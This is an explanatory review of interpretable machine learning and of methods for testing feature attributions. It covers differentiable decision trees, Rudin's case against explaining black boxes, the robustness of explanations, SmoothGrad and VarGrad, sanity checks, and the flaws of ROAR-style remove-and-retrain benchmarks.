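An ordinary decision tree grows by adding the best available split at each step, but the finished tree may not be the best possible. Yang and colleagues wanted to train all the splits together by gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks. Gradient descent needs outputs that change smoothly, but an ordinary split sends each case entirely down one branch. They therefore replaced these splits with soft binning, which divides a case between neighbouring bins.

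Take one feature *x* between 0 and 1, with cut points at 0.33 and 0.66. The network calculates a score for each of the three bins:

x, 2x − 0.33, 3x − 0.99.

The second score is higher than the first when *x* is above 0.33, and the third is higher than the second when *x* is above 0.66, so the correct bin has the highest score. The network divides the scores by a number called the temperature and converts them into shares that add up to 100%. At *x* = 0.5, the scores are 0.5, 0.67 and 0.51. The middle bin's share is 37% at a temperature of 1, 72% at 0.1 and almost 100% at 0.01. The shares change smoothly when a cut point moves, so training can adjust the cut points.

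Each leaf of the tree is a combination of bins, one for each feature. With *n* cut points per feature and *D* features, there are (n + 1)^D leaves. Two features with two cut points each produce nine leaves, but 12 such features produce 531,441. Yang and colleagues used only one cut point per feature in their main comparison, but even then 54 features would require about 18 quadrillion leaves. For data with more than 12 features, they trained ten trees on ten random features each and took a majority vote, which they acknowledge sacrifices interpretability. The vote did not always preserve accuracy either. On a forest-cover dataset with 54 features, it was right 49.0% of the time, compared with 93.9% for an ordinary tree. Across all 14 datasets, the ordinary tree was best or joint best on seven and the new method on five.

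*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) adds that the design cannot split on the same feature at different thresholds along one path, and that its splits are not truly hard without modification.

On a small dataset about cancer patients' survival, the new tree was slightly more accurate than the ordinary tree and did not use the ordinary tree's top-ranked feature. Several different rules can fit the same data. In *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018) tried to find them all. An expert could then choose the rule most likely to hold for new cases.

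They train several classifiers together and minimize

total prediction error + λ × sum of cos²θ over all pairs of classifiers,

where θ is the angle between two classifiers' gradients. A gradient shows which small change to the input would affect a classifier's output most. If two gradients are at right angles, cos²θ is zero, and the change that most affects one classifier has no immediate effect on the other. The penalty therefore pushes the classifiers towards different features, or different combinations of the same ones.

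In one experiment, the data had eight features and four correct rules, each using its own pair of features. All four rules agreed on the training data. An ordinary decision tree classified that data perfectly but mixed the rules together, which shows that a readable model can still fail to separate them. On test data where the rules disagreed, the tree matched each rule only 54% to 77% of the time, while the new method recovered all four closely.

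The experimental conditions favoured the method, because Ross and colleagues had built the data and knew how many rules to look for. Photographs are harder because two classifiers can satisfy the penalty by using alternate pixels, so the method must first compress the images into a few meaningful factors. The researchers had not yet tested whether people find the separate models easier to understand.

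### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Four months after the workshop, Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that courts, hospitals and lenders should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. Besides the COMPAS comparison, Rudin used a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid to show that black boxes are often no more accurate. The algorithms in that project differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and trying again.

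Rudin also argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. Even an explanation that closely matches the black box can mislead. For example, the news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in its model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so COMPAS may produce the same pattern without using race directly.

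Other problems arise when people use the scores. A judge who cannot see the COMPAS formula may not know that it leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries on each form. If clerks get 1% of them wrong, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms contain at least one mistake.

Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require organizations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take more computation and expertise to build, and that companies make money from secrecy. Rudin believes COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it, which makes it a better example of the harm done by secrecy than by complexity.

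An explanation can be useful, and even exactly right, without reproducing the whole model. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that the model would have approved her with $1,000 less debt. Anyone with access to the model can check whether this is true. Rudin objects that such statements don't help people combine the score with information from outside the database. That is a good reason to want more than one kind of explanation, but it doesn't make this one unfaithful. Rudin also accepts that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed a network that was relying on the word "portable" in X-ray images. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) also argues against the view that such explanations are mere rationalizations.

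This reply is weaker when the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that a provider can pick whichever of many possible local explanations suits it, without anyone being able to tell. The crescent experiment, in which a coefficient changed sign with the radius, shows how widely those explanations can differ. The argument is strongest for courts and lenders, which are among Rudin's main concerns.

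Later evidence from tabular data mostly supports Rudin on accuracy. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and sometimes for pairs of features. It scored 0.8430, compared with 0.8440 for the best black box. It took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while that black box took about 19 minutes. *XNNTab* (2025) describes an interpretable neural network that did about as well as XGBoost, the leading tree ensemble, on some datasets and slightly worse on others.

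Using an interpretable model still sometimes means lower accuracy or longer training. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a study by Johansson and colleagues of 16 drug-research tasks, in which opaque ensembles were somewhat more accurate. It also cites work by Andrew Bell and colleagues that found no general trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but also found that interpretable models were not inherently more explainable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train.

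For tables, then, there is a good case for at least Rudin's weaker rule.

### Facts, heartbeats and images

In *Interpreting Embedding Models of Knowledge Bases*, Gusmão, Correia and colleagues (2018) explained models that represent facts as positions in space and use them to predict missing facts. They extracted weighted rules, for example that a person probably shares their parents' religion, but found relevant rules for only about half of the cases. Rules learned directly from the facts were more accurate than the embedding model on one dataset (90.4% against 86.4%) but much less accurate on the other (56.6% against 82.6%).

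In *Techniques for visualizing LSTMs applied to electrocardiograms*, van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2017) compared four ways of showing which parts of a heartbeat a neural network used to classify it. The best method deleted as little of the signal as possible while reducing the score of the correct class as much as possible. With a cardiologist's help, they found that the important parts agreed well with medical theory, but the pictures became unreadable for patients' data with several signals at once.

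In *Interpretable Discovery in Large Image Data Sets*, Wagstaff and Lee (2018) repeatedly selected the image that differed most from those already chosen, and generated one picture of what was expected in it and another of what was new. Their method was the only one tested that found all 25 types of content within 300 selections from 6,712 images taken by the Curiosity rover on Mars. It also selected a second view of a sensor because the sensor had become covered in red dust. Wagstaff (2019) extended the tests to images of freshwater insects in *Visualizing Image Content to Explain Novel Image Discovery*.

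## How the papers tested feature attributions

The three remaining Stockholm papers examined feature attributions themselves. An attribution is hard to check because nobody knows how much each feature mattered to the model. Asking people whether a saliency map looks sensible doesn't solve the problem, because an accurate map can look wrong to them. If a network recognizes a bird by the branch it is sitting on, for example, the map should highlight the branch.

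Four methods for images come up repeatedly:

- Gradient saliency scores each pixel by how fast the class score changes when that pixel changes slightly.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images.
- SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradient maps.
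- VarGrad takes the variance of those maps instead of the average.

### Robustness to small changes

In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argued that similar inputs should receive similar explanations. They measured how far a method falls short of this near an input *x* by

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where e(x) is the list of feature scores, the bars stand for straight-line distance, and the maximum is over all inputs x′ in a small neighbourhood of *x*.

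Suppose a method gives two features the scores (0.8, 0.2), and the scores change to (0.2, 0.8) when the input moves by 0.1. The scores have moved by √(0.6² + 0.6²), or about 0.85, so the ratio of the change in scores to the change in input is about 8.5. Two nearly identical loan applicants would be told that different features mattered most. If the scores had changed only to (0.79, 0.21), the ratio would be about 0.14.

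No particular value counts as good, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the measure only to compare methods. Even these comparisons require care, because multiplying all of a method's scores by ten also multiplies its ratio by ten. A method that gave every input the same scores would have a ratio of zero, the best possible result. The measure can therefore be used to identify unstable methods, but a low ratio doesn't show that a method's explanations are correct.

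To find the maximum, the researchers searched the neighbourhood, computing a new explanation at each step. They allowed 200 steps per input for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. (SHAP scores a feature by its average effect when it joins different sets of the other features.) A short search can miss the maximum, so the results may understate how unstable these two methods are. For categorical data, where a tiny change makes no sense, the researchers compared real cases from the test set.

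One paper used LIME and SHAP to explain random forests trained on tabular data. In one housing dataset, two very similar inputs received considerably different explanations. The paper then tested seven methods on a neural network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Adding a little noise to an image barely changed the network's class probability but altered the explanations, sometimes dramatically. LIME was especially sensitive because it scores whole patches of pixels at once.

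The search took too much computation to repeat on many images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One of the few tested was a photograph of a bull mastiff. The search found a version that looked almost the same to a human, and the network still recognized the breed, with a probability of 0.7307 instead of 0.7308, but the gradient saliency map was markedly different.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves raised the objection that an unstable explanation may be appropriate for an unstable model. They answered that it depends on the explanation's purpose. A developer looking for bugs may want to see everything that influenced the output, including background noise. Someone who wants to learn about the subject being modelled needs to know which features the model uses consistently, so the explanation may have to be even more stable than the model.

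Both gradient maps of the dog photograph could be correct. A gradient map shows the slope of the model's function, and a function can have almost the same value at two nearby points but very different slopes, like the height of a rippled surface. In the researchers' two-feature example, LIME and SHAP were stable for a linear model and unstable for a neural network, which suggests that some of the instability comes from the model.

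Later work supports this. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024) proved that if a model's output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs, SHAP's scores for *d* features never change by more than 2√d × L times that distance. In their experiments, making the model smoother also made its explanations more robust. An analyst who gets unstable explanations may therefore need to change the model rather than the explanation method.

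### What SmoothGrad and VarGrad compute

Noisy copies of an image often produce clearer saliency maps than the image itself. To find out why, Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, wrote both methods as Taylor series. For a single input *x* and noise with standard deviation σ, SmoothGrad with many copies is approximately

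f′(x) + (σ²/2) f‴(x) + (σ⁴/8) f⁗′(x) + …,

where f is the class score, f′ is its gradient, and the later terms are its third, fifth and higher odd derivatives. The series for VarGrad starts with σ² f″(x)² and has no term for the gradient itself. In a linear model, for example, the gradient is the same everywhere, so VarGrad gives every feature a score of zero, however large its weight.

Seo and colleagues also concluded that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient, because no term in the series corresponds to smoothing. This is a mistake, since the terms together smooth the gradient. If the gradient varies as sin(kx), the series adds up to e^(−k²σ²/2) sin(kx). Fast ripples with kσ = 2 shrink to 14% of their height, while slow ones with kσ = 0.2 keep 98%.

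In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved that SmoothGrad is robust when it averages gradients over enough noisy copies of the input, and that more noise makes it more robust. They also proved that a simplified LIME, which samples around the input using the same noise, converges to the same explanation as SmoothGrad.

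The result about VarGrad is sound, and Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues cited it when describing the method in a better-known paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They also proposed two tests of whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. In one, they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change substantially in both tests.

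Plain gradient maps passed the test, as did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when the weights were random. Integrated gradients had a mixed result. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of layers, its map still showed the outline of a bird, but the positive and negative scores no longer matched the original ones. The outline remained because the method multiplies the gradients by the image.

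Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any model. Someone judging by eye could easily mistake the detector's output for an explanation. Passing the tests shows only that a map depends on the network, not that the highest-ranked pixels mattered most.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, tried to test the ranking itself. An obvious way is to delete the top-ranked pixels and see how much worse the network does. But an image full of grey holes is unlike anything the network saw in training, and it may fail for that reason alone. ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain, therefore trains a new network on the damaged images:

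1. Train a network and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Rank the pixels within each image by their scores.
3. Replace the top 10% with the average colour, and make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
4. Train a new network from scratch on each altered dataset.
5. Measure its accuracy on test images altered in the same way.

Lower accuracy is supposed to indicate a better ranking. The baseline is a network trained on images with randomly chosen pixels removed.

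With 90% of the pixels removed at random, a retrained ImageNet network was still right 63.53% of the time, compared with 76.68% on clean images. Without retraining, accuracy fell to 0.5%, mostly because the altered images were unlike those the network was trained on, rather than because they had lost information.

These figures come from the version published at NeurIPS in 2019. The Stockholm version already contained the method and the main findings for ImageNet, with slightly different figures (63.71% and 76.16%). It also reported that a network could reach 45.40% with 99% of the pixels gone. The later version added VarGrad, an edge detector as a control, and datasets of bird and food photographs. Its ImageNet results include both ROAR and the reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest:

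| Ranking method | Accuracy with top 90% removed (lower is better) | Accuracy with only top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% | 63.60% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% | 65.79% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 67.63% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 63.25% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 53.38% |

In the removal test, the gradient and integrated gradients did worse than random, and worse than an edge detector that does not use the network. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy gradient map before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the maps, did far better. The average of a set of squares equals the variance plus the square of the average, so SmoothGrad-Squared equals VarGrad plus the square of SmoothGrad.

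Hooker and colleagues tested squaring and averaging separately in the Stockholm version. At 90% removal, the plain gradient left an accuracy of 67.76%. Averaging noisy maps raised this to 70.29%, and squaring a single map lowered it to 62.31%. Doing both lowered it to 10.79%. They could not explain why the combination worked so well.

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) give a good explanation for the small gain from squaring. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so it leaves those with large negative scores in place. Suppose wheels are strong evidence for "truck" and weaker evidence for "car". In a photograph of a car, the wheels may get negative scores because they make "truck" more likely. ROAR then deletes the wheels from the trucks and leaves them on the cars, so a new network can learn that wheels mean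 "car". Squaring prevents this by making the negative scores positive. The finding that gradients are worse than random is therefore due as much to how ROAR handles signs as to the gradients themselves.

The reverse test nearly inverts the ranking of methods. In the table above, integrated gradients came first and VarGrad did worse than random. Hooker and colleagues preferred removal because it separated the methods more clearly, though a wide spread doesn't mean that a test measures the right thing. In the Stockholm version, the methods differed by up to 59.6 percentage points with removal, compared with 7.1 with keeping.

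Cai and colleagues prefer keeping the top pixels. In their tests of this kind on three small image datasets, integrated gradients consistently ranked first, as they had expected from theory. This agreement is only moderate support for the test, because such tests should partly establish whether the theory picks out the best method in practice. On ImageNet, integrated gradients did well with one network but no better than random with a transformer.

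Hooker and colleagues noted a further limitation, which arises when two features carry the same information and the model uses only one. A correct attribution gives the unused feature a score of zero, but removing the used one does not hurt the new model's performance, because it can rely on the other feature instead. They argued that this was a problem for very simple decision rules and not for the deep networks they had tested.

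### Blurred maps and random blocks

Song, Cha and Seo (2026) raised a more serious problem in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, at ICML's interpretability workshop in Seoul. Junghoon Seo was almost certainly also the lead author on the Stockholm SmoothGrad paper. The names match, both contact addresses begin with the same initials, and the 2026 paper cites work that a Junghoon Seo published in 2019 with members of the Stockholm team.

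The argument starts from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It implies that blurring an attribution map without looking at the model can't add information about the model. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, which covered three image datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal rates. A second filter, which replaces each value in the map with the highest one nearby, improved the ROAR score in 74.

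This result alone does not prove that ROAR is wrong. Blurring adds no information to the map, but it might still improve the ranking by removing noise, just as averaging several noisy measurements often gives a better estimate. Many of the improvements were also small.

Two other results in the paper show that this defence does not hold in general. The first is a theoretical example in which an image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and its label is the colour of the first. Half of the maps rank the first pixel higher and half the second, depending on which one the model relies on. ROAR removes the higher-ranked pixel, so the first pixel remains half the time, and the best possible accuracy after retraining is 75%.

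If every map is replaced with one that always ranks the first pixel higher, the maps no longer contain any information about the model. But the first pixel is now always removed, so accuracy falls to 50% and the ROAR score improves. This happens only because the replacement happens to favour the right pixel, so the example shows that the score can mislead, not how often it does. It also shows that ROAR gives a map a better score for finding the pixels that predict the label, whether or not the model uses them. A map that correctly shows that a model relies on a useless pixel gets a poor score.

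The second result is simpler and more convincing. Song and colleagues removed 90% of each bird photograph without using any attribution method. When they removed single pixels at random, the retrained network was right 62% of the time. When they removed one random rectangle of the same area, it was right 5.3% of the time. At 50% removal, the figures were 71% and 28%. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so removing scattered pixels leaves most of the picture recognizable, but removing a solid block can hide the whole bird.

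ROAR therefore favours maps whose high scores are clustered together. The researchers measured this clustering with total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and is low for a blurry map. Across the attribution methods, total variation accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the amount removed.

An earlier variant of ROAR, called ROAD (Remove and Debias), has the same problem. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that the shape of the removed area can itself reveal the correct class. For example, if a method deletes exactly the pixels of a bird, it leaves a bird-shaped hole. ROAD fills the holes with noisy estimates based on surrounding pixels, which makes their shape harder to detect. It also needs no retraining, which reduces computation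 by up to 99%. But Song and colleagues found that blurring improved ROAD scores too, in 78 of 81 comparisons.

Because of this, the 2019 ranking is not good evidence that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared are the best at finding what a network uses. Averaging many noisy maps may produce a smoother one, and smoothness alone can improve the score. The 2019 results on the bird photographs are also a reason for caution. Noise-averaged versions of Guided Backprop produced the two lowest accuracies at 90% removal, both about 5.2%, although the plain version's maps had hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network.

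The critique doesn't show that VarGrad is a bad method or that integrated gradients is better. The reverse test may have the opposite bias, because a few scattered pixels reveal more of a picture than a single small patch does.

### Current recommendations

Song and colleagues still consider ROAR and ROAD usable, but advise researchers to report total variation alongside these scores and not to rank methods by the scores alone. Their experiment also suggests comparing methods with a random block, which is a stricter baseline than random pixels.

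Cai and colleagues recommend testing in both directions. One test keeps the highest-ranked pixels, and the other removes those with the largest scores, whether positive or negative. A good method should do better than random in both. Using both tests doesn't remove the effect of clustering, but a method that benefits from clustered scores in one will probably do worse in the other. They retrain only the network's final layer, so that the test stays closer to the original model. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

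*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) proposes a benchmark, Meta-Rank, that combines results from several settings rather than using just one. This makes sense because methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey's survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 is perfect agreement). The survey also offers a ten-item checklist of assumptions that researchers should report, such as which blank image they used for comparison.

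Researchers still use ROAR to argue that a new method is the best. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that accuracy on a set of small photographs fell to about 30% when its method was used to remove half the pixels, lower than with any rival method. The paper treats this as proof that the method finds the features essential to the model's decisions. That conclusion would also require the method's maps to beat equally smooth maps that contain no information about the model.
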